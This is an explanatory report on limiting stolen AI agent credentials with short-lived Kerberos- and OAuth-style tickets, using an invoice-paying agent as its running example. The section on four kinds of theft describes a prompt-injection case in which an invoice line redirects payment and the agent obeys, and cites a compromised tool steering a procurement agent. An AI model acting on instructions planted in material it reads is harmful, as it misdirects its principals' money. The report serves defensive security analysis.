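# Short-lived, Kerberos-style tickets as a limit on stolen AI agent credentials

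## What is a captured agent credential, and what is an expiry time meant to do about it?

An AI agent is a program, driven by an AI model, that takes actions on online services for a person or an organisation. It carries credentials, which are data it presents to a service to show that it is allowed to act. A captured agent credential is one that somebody else has copied and can present in the agent's place. An old way to limit the harm is to give each credential an expiry time, after which services refuse it. Engineers at MIT built the Kerberos authentication system around this idea in the 1980s and called the credentials tickets. Designers of agent systems now use much the same method.

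### Agents, grants and tickets

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) distinguishes agents from other software by their ability to take action. An agent acts on outside systems based on decisions its model makes while running, whereas a chatbot returns text and ordinary software follows rules its programmers wrote in advance. An agent may work with no user present or act for a particular user throughout, and the definition in CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry security coalition, includes this distinction.

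A service treats an AI agent like any other client. For each request, the service must determine who is asking, on whose behalf, whether that party may take the requested action, and whether it may do so now. The agent's credentials provide the evidence for these decisions, and an expiry time affects only the last one.

The quickest way to equip an agent is to give it one's own password or login, which is usually called *impersonation*. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people do this a lot and that it is a bad idea in every context, because nobody can afterwards tell the person's actions from the agent's. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the alternative, *delegation*, in which the agent gets its own credential naming both the user and the agent. Whoever copies a person's own login can do whatever that person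 can do. Delegation can also limit the harm from theft, because a delegated credential can allow much less and expire much sooner.

When a person delegates to an agent, they give it a *grant*. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as part of the user's authority, handed over under stated conditions. The paper distinguishes it from a permission, which covers one specific operation, and from an approval, which is explicit consent to a sensitive step. A grant may last for a day or a year.

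The credentials issued under a grant can expire much sooner than the grant itself. A trusted server, the *issuer*, uses the grant to issue tickets. A *ticket* is a sealed or signed statement of who may use which service, from when until when, and the time between its start and its end is its *lifetime*. Newer systems use the word "token" instead of Kerberos's "ticket", but here the two words mean the same thing. The seal or signature prevents anyone from editing the contents, including the end time. When a ticket expires, the agent needs another. To avoid asking the person every few minutes, the agent usually also holds a *renewal credential*, which it shows to the issuer to get the next ticket.

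Many tickets are *bearer tokens*. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines these as tokens that any holder can use in whatever way any other holder can, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Other tickets are tied to a secret key and require *proof of possession*, meaning that whoever presents the ticket must also show control of the key, without sending the key itself. A thief who finds such a ticket in a log file cannot use it without the key. South points out that the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-stakes operations, such as bank transfers, requires tickets of this kind. Many agents still use bearer tokens, often kept in configuration files and logs that many people can read.

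### The invoice agent

Suppose the bookkeeper of a small firm lets an agent settle the firm's invoices from 09:00 to 17:00 on one day. That permission is the grant. The agent reads the firm's mail to find invoices, queries an accounts system to check that the firm owes the money, and pays through a bank. A different organisation runs each of these three services and decides for itself whether to accept a ticket.

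The agent holds a different ticket for each service. Its first ticket for the bank is valid from 09:00 to 09:10, and whenever a ticket expires, the agent fetches a new one from the issuer. This example assumes bearer tickets, for which the expiry time matters most. At 09:04 a thief copies the bank ticket, perhaps from a log where a tool has recorded the agent's whole request.

After the theft, the agent still has its ticket and keeps paying invoices with it, so the first sign of trouble has to come from somewhere else, and it may come late. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) note in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft NIST guide for US agencies and their cloud providers, that in many real cases a compromise was discovered only by monitoring account activity and studying logs. Suppose the bookkeeper spots an unfamiliar payment at 09:40 and telephones the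 bank.

| Time | Event | The thief's copy of the bank ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The issuer hands the agent a bank ticket | Does not exist yet |
| 09:04 | The thief copies the ticket | The bank accepts it |
| 09:10 | The ticket reaches its end time | The bank refuses it from now on |
| 09:40 | The bookkeeper detects the theft | Useless for the past half hour |
| 17:00 | The grant ends | Still useless |

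The *exposure window* is the time during which a captured credential is still accepted. Here it lasts six minutes, from 09:04 to 09:10. In general, if a ticket starts at time *s*, has lifetime *T*, and a thief copies it at time *c*, the window is *s* + *T* − *c*. It is never longer than *T*, and it comes close to *T* only if the thief copies the ticket just after it is issued.

The main attraction of an end time is that it takes effect whether or not anybody has noticed the theft, so the formula does not include the moment of detection. Had the agent carried a permanent key instead, the thief could have used it until at least 09:40, and for months if the bookkeeper seldom looked at the statements. Early detection can still help. If the bookkeeper had caught the thief at 09:06 and the bank had cancelled the ticket at 09:07, the window would have shrunk to three minutes. But the bookkeeper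 would have to notice the theft and tell the bank, and the bank would have to act, all within ten minutes.

The window is how long the bank accepts the ticket, not a limit on how much harm the thief does in that time. Expiry at 09:10 does not reverse a payment made at 09:05. Six minutes is short for a person typing at a keyboard but rather long for a program, and recent attackers have moved fast.

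### Four events that pass for one

People use "stolen credential" loosely for at least four different events. The end time of the bank ticket has a different effect on each.

The most limited is *replay*. The thief records one finished message, such as the order to pay a stationer's invoice, and sends it again unchanged. If the bank accepts the copy, it pays the stationer twice. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, list this as a separate threat, in which someone resends or delays an old, valid message and so causes a repeated action. After 09:10 the recorded order fails, because the ticket inside it has expired. Before 09:10 the bank has to recognise the duplicate some other way, for instance by keeping a record of the orders it has carried out. Jones and Hardt use "token replay" more broadly, for an attacker's attempt to use a token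 that has already been used at the same service, which would also cover a thief who attaches an old ticket to a new order. Here replay means only resending the same message.

A thief who has *copied the ticket* can write new orders. With a bearer ticket, the thief can pay any account the ticket allows, in any amount it allows, as often as time permits, and a bank that checks for duplicate orders will find none. The copy won't work at the mail provider or the accounts company if the issuer has made the ticket valid only at the bank and the other two check this. The end time is designed for this kind of theft, which it limits to six minutes.

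The damage can be much greater if the thief has copied the *renewal credential*. At 09:10 the thief asks the issuer for the next ticket, just as the agent does, and receives one that is valid until 09:20. Each ticket still expires after ten minutes, but the thief can keep making payments until 17:00, or later if the renewal credential outlives the grant. Cutting the ticket lifetime to one minute would only make the thief ask more often. This is a realistic risk. In the sample reply Jones and Hardt print, the issuer delivers a one-hour token and a renewal credential together, so one careless line in a log could leak both. However, the thief must keep returning to the issuer, which can refuse. Galluzzo and Regenscheid count this as a reason to use renewal credentials, since services then don't have to make every ticket cancellable. They also want extra protection for renewal credentials held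 by machines, including some means of detecting a compromise.

In the last case, somebody misleads the agent or takes it over, and the agent uses its own valid tickets to do the attacker's work. No credential leaves the agent. For example, an invoice arrives by mail with a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. The agent treats the line as an instruction and pays. Zhou and Zhang attribute this weakness to the fact that instructions and outside material reach the model mixed together, so text that should only inform a decision can steer it, even though its author has no right to authorise anything.

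The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national cyber agencies co-wrote, describes a case similar to the invoice example. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a *confused deputy*.

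A short ticket lifetime does almost nothing here, because the misled agent fetches a new ticket at 09:10 as usual and continues. Tying the ticket to a key does not help either, since the agent holds the key. The size of the grant, its end at 17:00, and any checks the firm or the bank applies to the payment limit the loss. An attacker who controls the agent's machine, rather than just misleading its model, may also copy the renewal credential and keep using it from elsewhere after the firm has cleaned the machine up.

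### What the end time can promise

Standards writers claim only a modest benefit from expiry. Jones and Hardt require issuers to limit the lifetime of bearer tokens as a defence against capture and reuse, and say this reduces the impact of a leaked token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid give the same reason and add that riskier resources call for shorter lifetimes. Neither pair suggests that expiry prevents theft or stops a thief from using a token before it expires.

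Cancelling a stolen ticket may not be enough, partly because many services accept a ticket by checking its seal, without contacting the issuer, so they do not automatically learn that the issuer has withdrawn it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid concede that such systems cannot always cancel a ticket everywhere immediately. With three organisations involved, the bookkeeper would have to rely on each of them being notified. The end time does not depend on that notice, because it is already in the ticket when the agent presents it.

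South objects that time is a poor way to limit agents, because a fast agent, or a thief with a fast program, can do a great deal in a few minutes. South would also limit how many operations a credential allows. In the invoice example, a ticket good for one payment would limit the loss more tightly than a ticket good for ten minutes. But somebody has to keep count of the operations, while a bank needs only a clock to check an end time.

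So the guarantee, put narrowly, is that after 09:10 the bank will refuse the ticket that the thief copied at 09:04, whoever presents it and whether or not anyone has noticed. Even this rests on several conditions:

- The bank must check the end time on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permission decisions made earlier, so that an attacker can reach functions that should have needed a fresh check.
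- The bank's clock must be roughly right, and any leeway that the bank allows for clock differences lengthens the window.
- The thief must be unable to change the end time or to obtain another ticket.
- Nothing that the thief starts before 09:10 may keep running by itself. If the thief uses the ticket at 09:05 to schedule a transfer for noon, the bank may well carry it out at noon without asking for a ticket again.

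The usefulness of the expiry time depends on how far real systems meet these conditions, and on how much a thief can take in six minutes even when they do.

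## How does Kerberos limit the life of a ticket?

Kerberos seals each ticket, including its start and end times, by encrypting it. Each service checks these times against its own clock. The protocol that MIT's engineers based Kerberos on had no end times, and much of the later design repairs that omission.

### From 1978 to Project Athena

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, described how two parties could prove their identities to each other over a network that anyone can tap. Each party shares a secret key with a trusted server. When A wants to talk to B, the server makes up a *session key*, a temporary key for that conversation, and the parties exchange five messages:

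1. A sends the server both names and a number that A has never used before.
2. The server sends A the session key, B's name, A's number and a packet for B, all encrypted under A's secret key.
3. A forwards the packet to B. It contains the session key and A's name, encrypted under B's secret key.
4. B sends A a new number, encrypted under the session key.
5. A subtracts one from the number and sends it back, again encrypted under the session key.

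The Kerberos ticket developed from the packet in message 3, which has no date on it. Needham and Schroeder saw that B could not tell a new packet from a recording without remembering every key A had used. They added messages 4 and 5 because someone who merely replays a recording cannot respond to a number that B has just made up. They avoided timestamps here because these would need a reliable source of time across the whole network.

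This works as long as old session keys stay secret. Suppose a thief recorded message 3 a year ago and has since found the session key from that conversation, perhaps on a discarded disk. The thief sends B the old packet. B decrypts it, finds A's name and a key, and sends back a new number encrypted under that key. The thief decrypts the number, subtracts one and returns the right answer. The attack would work even if A had changed secret keys in the meantime, because the server encrypted the packet under B's key.

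In the 1978 protocol, an enemy with a leaked session key and a copied packet could "pretend indefinitely" to be A, as *Authentication Revisited* later put it. Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, showed that timestamps prevent such replays. In their version, the server adds the time of issue to its reply and to the packet for B, so B can refuse a packet that is too old. The timestamp also makes messages 4 and 5 unnecessary.

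*Kerberos With Clocks Adrift* (Davis, Geer and Ts'o, 1996) recounts that Denning and Sacco wanted session keys to expire and be replaced regularly, and thought that clocks accurate to the minute would be good enough. It adds that regular replacement makes a session key less profitable to steal or to break by cryptanalysis, presumably because the attacker has less time to use the key.

Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, built these ideas into Kerberos in the mid-1980s. Anyone could restart an Athena workstation with their own operating system, so a service could not rely on the workstation to identify its user. *Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) reports that a prototype went into production in September 1986. From January 1987 it was the only means of authenticating Athena's 5,000 users, 650 workstations and 65 servers.

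According to *Kerberos Authentication and Authorization System* (Miller, Neuman and colleagues, 1988), someone who obtains a session key can pose as its owner until the tickets already issued expire, which usually takes several hours. That is much longer than the ten-minute life of the bank ticket in the invoice example, but Miller and colleagues considered the Athena environment unsuitable for bank transactions and were mainly protecting printers, mail and personal files.

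### Login, ticket request, service request

*The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005) specifies the current version, Kerberos 5, as an internet standard. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm runs it on the office network, and the bookkeeper wants to open a ledger on the firm's file server.

The issuer, called the *key distribution centre* (KDC) in Kerberos, keeps a database of long-term secret keys. It shares one key with the bookkeeper, derived from the bookkeeper's password, and another with the file server. The KDC has two parts, usually run as a single program: an *authentication server* that handles logins and a *ticket-granting server* that handles later ticket requests. The bookkeeper goes through three exchanges to log in with a password and open a ledger.

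At login, the workstation sends the authentication server a request that anyone on the network can read. It contains the bookkeeper's name, the service the bookkeeper wants a ticket for, the end time the workstation would like, and a random number. The service at this stage is normally the ticket-granting server itself. The reply has two parts:

- a *ticket-granting ticket*, encrypted under the ticket-granting server's key, which the bookkeeper can store and send but cannot read
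- a session key, the ticket's times and the random number, encrypted under the bookkeeper's key.

The workstation converts the typed password into the key, decrypts the second part and checks that the random number is the one it sent. It can then erase both the password and the key.

In the basic protocol, the authentication server answers anybody who claims to be the bookkeeper, because only the real bookkeeper can decrypt the useful part of the reply. But a stranger can request that reply and test password guesses against it offline for as long as they like. Neuman and colleagues therefore strongly encourage sites to require *pre-authentication*, for example by having the workstation send the current time encrypted under the bookkeeper's key.

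When the bookkeeper opens the ledger, the workstation needs a ticket for the file server. It sends the ticket-granting server the ticket-granting ticket, the file server's name and an *authenticator*, a short message containing the bookkeeper's name and the current time, encrypted under the session key from login. The ticket-granting server decrypts the ticket, finds a copy of the session key inside, and uses it to decrypt the authenticator. It then makes a second session key for the bookkeeper and the file server to share. It puts one copy in the new ticket, encrypted under the file server's key, and sends another to the workstation, encrypted under the first session key.

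Finally, the workstation sends the file server the new ticket and a new authenticator encrypted under the second session key. The file server decrypts the ticket with its own long-term key and uses the session key inside to decrypt the authenticator. If the workstation has asked the server to prove its identity, the server returns the time from the authenticator, encrypted under the same session key. The file server does not contact the issuer at any point.

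| What crosses the network | Encrypted under | Who can read it, apart from the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Login request | Nothing | Anyone |
| Ticket-granting ticket | The ticket-granting server's key | Nobody |
| First session key, in the login reply | The bookkeeper's key | The workstation, once it has the password |
| Authenticator for the ticket-granting server | First session key | The workstation |
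| File server ticket | The file server's key | The file server |
| Second session key, in the ticket reply | First session key | The workstation |
| Authenticator for the file server | Second session key | The workstation and the file server |

The ticket-granting ticket lets the workstation keep only secrets that expire. Without it, the workstation would have to request every ticket from the authentication server, which would mean either keeping the password-derived key in memory all day or asking the user for the password whenever they needed a new service. Steiner and colleagues conclude that if nobody has tampered with the workstation's software beforehand, nothing left on it will let anyone impersonate the user after the ticket-granting ticket's end time.

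### Who decides when a ticket ends

A Kerberos 5 ticket can carry four times:

- *authtime* is when the user first logged in. Tickets derived from that login normally all have the same authtime.
- *starttime* is when the ticket becomes valid.
- *endtime* is when it stops being valid.
- *renew-till* appears only in renewable tickets, and is the latest endtime that any renewal can give.

The client asks for an endtime, and the issuer can shorten it. At login, the issuer chooses the earlier of the requested time and a limit that local policy sets. In the version of this rule that Neuman and colleagues spell out, for a ticket starting at time *s*, the endtime is the earliest of:

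- the time the client requested
- *s* plus the maximum lifetime for this client
- *s* plus the maximum lifetime for this service
- *s* plus the maximum lifetime for the whole site.

An administrator can therefore give one untrustworthy client short tickets, or protect one sensitive service with them, without changing anything for everybody else.

The ticket-granting server uses a slightly different rule, under which a service ticket ends at the earliest of the requested time, the endtime of the ticket-granting ticket, and that ticket's starttime plus the smaller of the service's and the site's maximum lifetimes. So a service ticket never outlasts the ticket-granting ticket it came from. A service ticket fetched ten minutes before the ticket-granting ticket expires lasts ten minutes at most.

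Read literally, the last of these limits counts from the start of the ticket-granting ticket, which has an odd consequence. Suppose a payroll server has a maximum of two hours and the bookkeeper logged in at 09:00. A payroll ticket fetched at 10:30 ends at 11:00, and after that the bookkeeper needs a newer ticket-granting ticket to get another. Steiner and colleagues describe a simpler rule for the earlier version, in which a service ticket lasted for the shorter of the service's default lifetime and the remaining life of the ticket-granting ticket.

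Neuman and colleagues recommend these settings for an issuer:

| Setting | Recommended value |
|---|---|
| Minimum ticket lifetime | 5 minutes |
| Maximum ticket lifetime | 1 day |
| Maximum lifetime including renewals | 1 week |
| Allowed difference between clocks | 5 minutes |

At login, the issuer returns an error if a client requests a ticket lifetime shorter than the minimum. The ten-minute bank ticket would be just long enough, but a one-minute ticket would be refused unless the administrator lowered the minimum.

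Athena's ticket-granting tickets lasted eight hours in 1988. The format at the time stored the lifetime in one byte, in units of five minutes, so no ticket could last longer than 21 hours and 15 minutes.

Steiner and colleagues describe the choice of ticket lifetime as a trade-off between security and convenience. A longer-lived ticket is more useful to a thief, who might find it because a user forgot to log out of a public workstation, or because the thief has administrator access to a machine that several people share. But a shorter-lived ticket-granting ticket makes the user type the password more often. Shorter-lived service tickets don't add this inconvenience, because the workstation can replace them without involving the user.

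Neuman and colleagues call the endtime an upper bound and also allow a service to reject a ticket before it expires. A very strict service might check the authtime and refuse anyone who logged in too long ago, even if the ticket was issued recently.

### Why a copied ticket is not enough

An eavesdropper can copy a ticket without breaking any encryption, because the client sends the encrypted block across the network as it is. If the ticket were a bearer token, the eavesdropper could now use it. The authenticator prevents this. When a ticket and an authenticator arrive, the service goes through the following checks:

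1. It decrypts the ticket with its own key, and rejects it if anyone has altered it.
2. It decrypts the authenticator with the session key from the ticket.
3. It checks that the client's name is the same in both.
4. If the ticket lists network addresses, it checks that the request came from one of them.
5. It compares the time in the authenticator with its own clock, and rejects a difference of more than, typically, five minutes.
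6. It checks that it has not seen this authenticator before.
7. It checks the ticket's starttime and endtime, with the same leeway for clock differences.

If a thief on the office network copies the file server ticket at 10:31, using it at 11:00 requires an authenticator that contains a time close to 11:00. The thief needs the second session key to make one. That key has crossed the network twice, once inside the ticket and once in the reply from the ticket-granting server, but the thief can't decrypt either copy, so the ticket is useless by itself.

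The thief could instead copy the bookkeeper's authenticator along with the ticket and resend both. At 11:00 this fails because the authenticator is half an hour old. At 10:33 the timestamp is still acceptable, so something else has to stop the replay. Denning and Sacco's earlier protocol had the same gap. A catalogue of security protocols at LSV, a French research laboratory, lists an attack that Gavin Lowe published in 1997, in which an enemy resends the packet meant for B, and B accepts it as a request to set up a new shared key.

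Kerberos closes the gap with a *replay cache*, a list of the authenticators that a service has received recently. For each one, the service records at least its own name, the client's name and the time down to the microsecond, and it refuses any later authenticator that matches. The list stays short because the service can delete an entry after about five minutes, when the authenticator would fail the clock check. Needham and Schroeder proposed something very similar in 1978 for electronic mail, where the recipient cannot challenge a sender who may no longer be available. The recipient would keep a register of senders and timestamps, refuse any message already in it or older than a fixed interval, and discard entries once they passed that age.

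In 1988 the cache was optional. Steiner and colleagues say only that a server is "allowed" to keep track of past requests. By 2005 Neuman and colleagues require it, unless the service has another suitable protection against replay. They also cover two ways in which it could fail:

- If a service loses its list, for example in a crash, it must refuse all requests until the five minutes have passed. Otherwise a thief could wait for the crash and then resend a recent message.
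- If several services share one long-term key, they must share one list as well. Otherwise a thief could take an authenticator from one of them to another that has not seen it.

The alternative is to go back to challenges like the one in message 4 of the 1978 protocol, which do not depend on synchronised clocks. Davis and colleagues point out that these always take at least one more message. In *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, Neuman and Stubblebine (1993) argue that a protocol needs timestamps if clients are to authenticate repeatedly without returning to the server each time.

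All of this protects against theft from the network, but not from the workstation, which stores tickets and their session keys together. Neuman and colleagues call each pair "credentials". A thief who copies both can keep making new authenticators, and the file server will accept them until the ticket expires. A Kerberos ticket therefore requires proof of possession, but that proof is reliable only if the session key is protected. The endtime matters most when that protection has failed.

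The address check in step 4 was meant to make stolen credentials harder to use elsewhere. Neuman and colleagues say that it does, but that a thief who controls the workstation can still use the credentials from there. They now recommend that sites allow tickets without addresses, because so many networks translate addresses.

### Renewing a ticket and handing it on

If a job that runs for two days holds a two-day ticket, a thief who steals the ticket may be able to use it for up to two days. If the job instead holds short tickets and logs in again whenever one expires, it needs permanent access to the user's long-term key, which Neuman and colleagues consider an even greater risk.

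Kerberos offers *renewable* tickets as a compromise. Before the current endtime, the client presents the ticket to the issuer and receives a new one with a new session key and a later endtime. The new ticket has the same lifetime as the old one, counted from the moment of renewal, unless that would run past renew-till, in which case it ends at renew-till. The issuer will not renew a ticket that has already expired.

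As with any renewal credential, a thief who copies a renewable ticket and its session key can renew the ticket until someone reports the theft and the issuer refuses to renew it.

Steiner and colleagues listed delegation as an open problem in 1988. They wanted a server to be able to fetch a user's protected files on the user's behalf, but the user might not trust the server with everything. Kerberos 5 has two further kinds of ticket that let a user hand authority to another person or program. They differ greatly in how much authority the delegate receives.

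A *proxiable* ticket-granting ticket lets the user obtain a ticket for one particular service that can be used from a different network address. The standard example is printing. To print the ledger, which is on the file server, the bookkeeper gives a print server a proxy ticket for the file server. The print server can then fetch the ledger in the bookkeeper's name, but it cannot use this ticket to read the bookkeeper's mail or obtain tickets for other services.

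With a *forwardable* ticket-granting ticket, the user can obtain another ticket-granting ticket for use from a different address. This is convenient for someone who logs in to a remote machine and wants everything to work there as it does locally. But the remote machine can then request a ticket for any service the user could reach, which gives it complete use of the user's identity. If the original ticket was renewable, the forwarded one can be too.

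The default settings reflect this difference. A client normally asks for a proxiable ticket-granting ticket, but the user has to request a forwardable one specifically. The issuer marks proxy tickets, forwarded tickets, and every ticket derived from a forwarded one. A service can treat marked tickets differently, for instance by asking the delegate to authenticate separately to leave an audit trail.

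The delegate needs the session key as well as the ticket, so the client sends both, encrypting the session key under a key it already shares with the delegate. Passing on a ticket does not extend its life. A proxy ticket obtained at 11:15 from a ticket-granting ticket that expires at 13:00 will expire by 13:00.

The user can narrow a ticket further with a field called *authorization-data*, which Neuman and colleagues say would be better named "restrictions". The bookkeeper could put the ledger's file name in it, and the file server would then let the print server read only that file. Anyone who holds the credentials can add restrictions when obtaining a further ticket, but adding an entry cannot increase what the ticket allows. The restrictions work only if the service enforces them. Many older implementations ignore restrictions they do not recognise, so it is unsafe to rely on the field.

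Kerberos also has *postdated* tickets, for work that starts later. If the bookkeeper queues a report at noon to run at midnight, a ticket valid from noon would sit in the queue for twelve hours, during which a thief could steal and use it. The issuer can instead mark the ticket as invalid and give it a starttime of midnight. At midnight, the job presents the ticket to the issuer, which activates it unless somebody has reported it stolen.

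### One working day

Suppose the firm's site limits are four hours for a ticket and ten hours including renewals, and no client or service has a shorter limit. At 09:00 the bookkeeper logs in, and the workstation requests a renewable ticket-granting ticket that ends at 17:00. The issuer changes the end time to 13:00 and sets the renew-till time to 19:00.

| Time | Event | New ticket ends | What sets the end |
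|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The bookkeeper types the password and receives a ticket-granting ticket | 13:00 | The site's four-hour limit |
| 10:30 | The workstation fetches a file server ticket | 13:00 | The end of the ticket-granting ticket |
| 11:15 | The print server receives a proxy ticket for the file server | 13:00 | The end of the ticket-granting ticket |
| 12:50 | The workstation renews the ticket-granting ticket | 16:50 | The old four-hour lifetime, counted from 12:50 |
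| 13:10 | The first file server ticket has expired, and the workstation fetches another | 16:50 | The end of the renewed ticket-granting ticket |
| 16:40 | The workstation renews again | 19:00 | Renew-till, since four more hours would run to 20:40 |
| 19:00 | The ticket-granting ticket expires for good | None | The bookkeeper must type the password again |

The authtime stays at 09:00 throughout, so at 18:00 a service can still see that the bookkeeper last typed the password nine hours earlier. If the workstation had been asleep from 12:45 to 13:15, it would have missed the renewal, and the bookkeeper would have had to type the password again after lunch.

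Suppose a thief breaks into the workstation at 11:00. If the thief copies only the file server ticket and its session key, these will work at the file server until 13:00, plus a few minutes' leeway for clock differences. If the thief copies the ticket-granting ticket and its session key, the thief can get tickets for every service the bookkeeper uses, and can keep renewing the ticket-granting ticket until 19:00, as the workstation does. Reporting the theft to the issuer would stop the thief from getting more tickets, but those already issued would work until they expired. The thief could not keep access by changing the bookkeeper's password with either set of credentials, because the password-changing service accepts only a ticket that comes directly from a login with the current password.

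These limits depend on the firm's settings. At the longest values Neuman and colleagues recommend, a stolen file server ticket could work for up to a day and a stolen ticket-granting ticket for up to a week.

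## How can such tickets be issued to an AI agent that acts across several services?

MIT built Kerberos for one organisation's network, where every user and server shares a key with the same issuer. The invoice agent deals with a mail provider, an accounts company and a bank, which have no common issuer. Agents that work across companies usually get their tickets through OAuth, a family of internet standards for giving a program limited access to someone's account on another service. Most parts of Kerberos have a counterpart in OAuth, but some of the limits on how long a ticket lasts do not.

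### The same parts under other names

In OAuth, the issuer is called the *authorisation server*. To connect the agent to the bank, the bookkeeper opens the bank's authorisation server in a browser, logs in and approves what the agent may do. The server gives the agent's software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an *access token* (the bank ticket) and a *refresh token* (the renewal credential).

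| Kerberos | OAuth | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Key distribution centre | Authorisation server | The bank's login and approval system |
| Ticket-granting ticket | Refresh token | What the agent uses at 09:10 to get the next bank ticket |
| Service ticket | Access token limited to one service | The bank ticket, which the accounts company refuses |
| endtime | Expiry time | 09:10 |
| renew-till | No required counterpart | 17:00, if the bank enforces it |
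| Proxy ticket, constrained delegation | Token exchange | A narrower bank ticket for a second agent |

NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) requires every token to contain information similar to that in a Kerberos ticket. Each token must include the issuer, the user, the intended service, the time of issue, the period of validity, the time of the user's last login (Kerberos's authtime), a unique identifier and a signature.

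The refresh token matches the ticket-granting ticket less closely. A ticket-granting ticket gives access to every service the user can reach, while a refresh token works at one authorisation server and grants only what the user approved there. A thief who copies the bank's refresh token therefore gains nothing at the mail provider. But the invoice agent now needs three refresh tokens, and it probably keeps them all in the same place.

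A renewable Kerberos ticket has a final deadline. By contrast, the core OAuth standard (Hardt, 2012) defines a reply with a field for the access token's lifetime but none for the refresh token's. If the bookkeeper wants the agent's access to end at 17:00, the bank has to offer that option and enforce it. Otherwise the agent, or a thief with its refresh token, may still be getting ten-minute tickets next month.

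### Handing authority to another program

The user's own workstation has to fetch a Kerberos proxy ticket. Microsoft later added *constrained delegation*, which lets a service request a ticket in the user's name. Suppose the firm's expenses website needs to read the file server as the bookkeeper. The website sends the key distribution centre the service ticket that the bookkeeper used to reach it, and requests a file server ticket in the bookkeeper's name. The centre issues it only if an administrator has listed the file server among the services that this website may use for other people. The website never holds the bookkeeper's ticket-granting ticket.

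*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard usually called RFC 8693, offers something similar. A program sends the authorisation server a *subject token*, which represents the person it is to act for, and may add an *actor token*, which identifies the program itself. The request also names the service the program needs to reach. The server returns a new token for that service, with a field identifying the program. If that program delegates to another, the next token can list both, so the bank's log can show that one agent made a payment on behalf of a second agent, which was acting for the bookkeeper.

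Kerberos builds limits into this step, whereas token exchange leaves them to the server's policy. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues let the server consider the old token's expiry when setting the new one's, but do not require it to. They also let the server issue a refresh token with the exchange, for cases where the program must continue after the original credential is no longer valid.

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes two further weaknesses. Under RFC 8693, the list of earlier actors is only informational, so nothing forces authority to shrink as it passes from agent to agent. The list can also be false. In February 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group learned of an attack called *splicing*, in which a compromised program in the middle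 of a chain sends the issuer a subject token from one delegation with an actor token from another, and the issuer signs a token for a delegation that never took place.

### Where the comparison breaks down

OAuth issuers commonly sign their tokens with a private key and publish the matching public key, so that any service can check a token. A Kerberos issuer instead shares a secret key with each service, and someone who steals a service's key can forge tickets for that service, in any name and with any end time. A service that only checks signatures holds no key that can forge tokens. But someone who steals the issuer's private key can forge tokens that work at every service that trusts the issuer.

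NIST describes an attack in which foreign hackers forged tokens with a signing key stolen from a cloud vendor and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The key was meant for commercial customers, and the government email systems should have rejected it. Expiry times on tokens don't stop a forger, who can set any expiry time, so the signing key itself needs to expire. In their December 2025 draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend using a signing key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider's customers share it, three months if each customer has its own, and a year if it is kept on an agency's own premises.

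Separate ownership is a harder problem than the change of cryptography. A Kerberos *realm* is the set of users and services under one administration, which can set a maximum ticket lifetime for all of them. Realms can be joined by having their issuers share a key, but a large bank is unlikely to do this with a small firm's office server. Public-key signatures remove the need for a shared key, but the bank would still have to trust the firm to identify its bookkeeper properly and keep its signing key safe.

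The bank, the mail provider and the accounts company each run their own authorisation server and choose how long their tickets last. The bank's tickets might last ten minutes, while the mail provider's might last a day. The bookkeeper cannot shorten the mail ticket's lifetime, even though the mail may contain the invoices, account numbers and password-reset links that a thief needs.

The *identity chaining* draft, which the IETF approved for publication in 2026, is further along than most attempts to connect such issuers. It lets a program exchange a token from its own organisation for a signed statement that another organisation's issuer accepts. Sweeney points out that this preserves the user's identity from one organisation to the next but does not limit what each program may do along the way.

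### A key distribution centre for agents

The closest thing to Kerberos for AI agents is the system in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Kim and Kim adapted Auth, an open-source issuer that they describe as a key distribution centre. Auth is part of a toolkit for authorising devices and other networked programs. It already issued session keys with end times, but users could not request a key for someone else to use. Kim and Kim added this ability and built a website that accepts the keys.

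Auth shares a longer-term *distribution key* with every user, agent and website, and uses it to deliver session keys safely. Distribution keys also expire. In the example database, the user's and the website's keys last until January 2027, while the agents' keys expire about fourteen months earlier. Each agent also belongs to a high-, medium- or low-trust group, which determines two time limits on its session keys. *Relative validity* is counted from the first access, and *absolute validity* is the deadline for the last access attempt.

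| Agent's trust level | Absolute validity | Relative validity |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Medium | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Low | 6 hours | 5 minutes |

These are example settings, which whoever runs the issuer can change. A delegation goes as follows:

1. The user asks Auth for a session key for an agent and states the agent's trust level.
2. Auth looks up the time limits, creates the key and stores it without an owner. It sends the user only the key's identifying number.
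3. The user passes this number to the agent.
4. The agent sends the number to Auth, which checks that the agent belongs to a group entitled to the key.
5. Auth gives the agent the key and records it as an owner. If the agent asks for the same key again, Auth refuses.
6. The agent opens the website's login page, which displays a *nonce*, a 32-digit random number for this login. From the nonce and the session key, the agent computes a short code that nobody could produce without the key. It submits the code and the key's number.
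7. The website sends the key's number to Auth, which checks that the website is entitled to the key, and returns the key and the agent's trust group.
8. The website computes the code for itself and lets the agent in if the two codes match.

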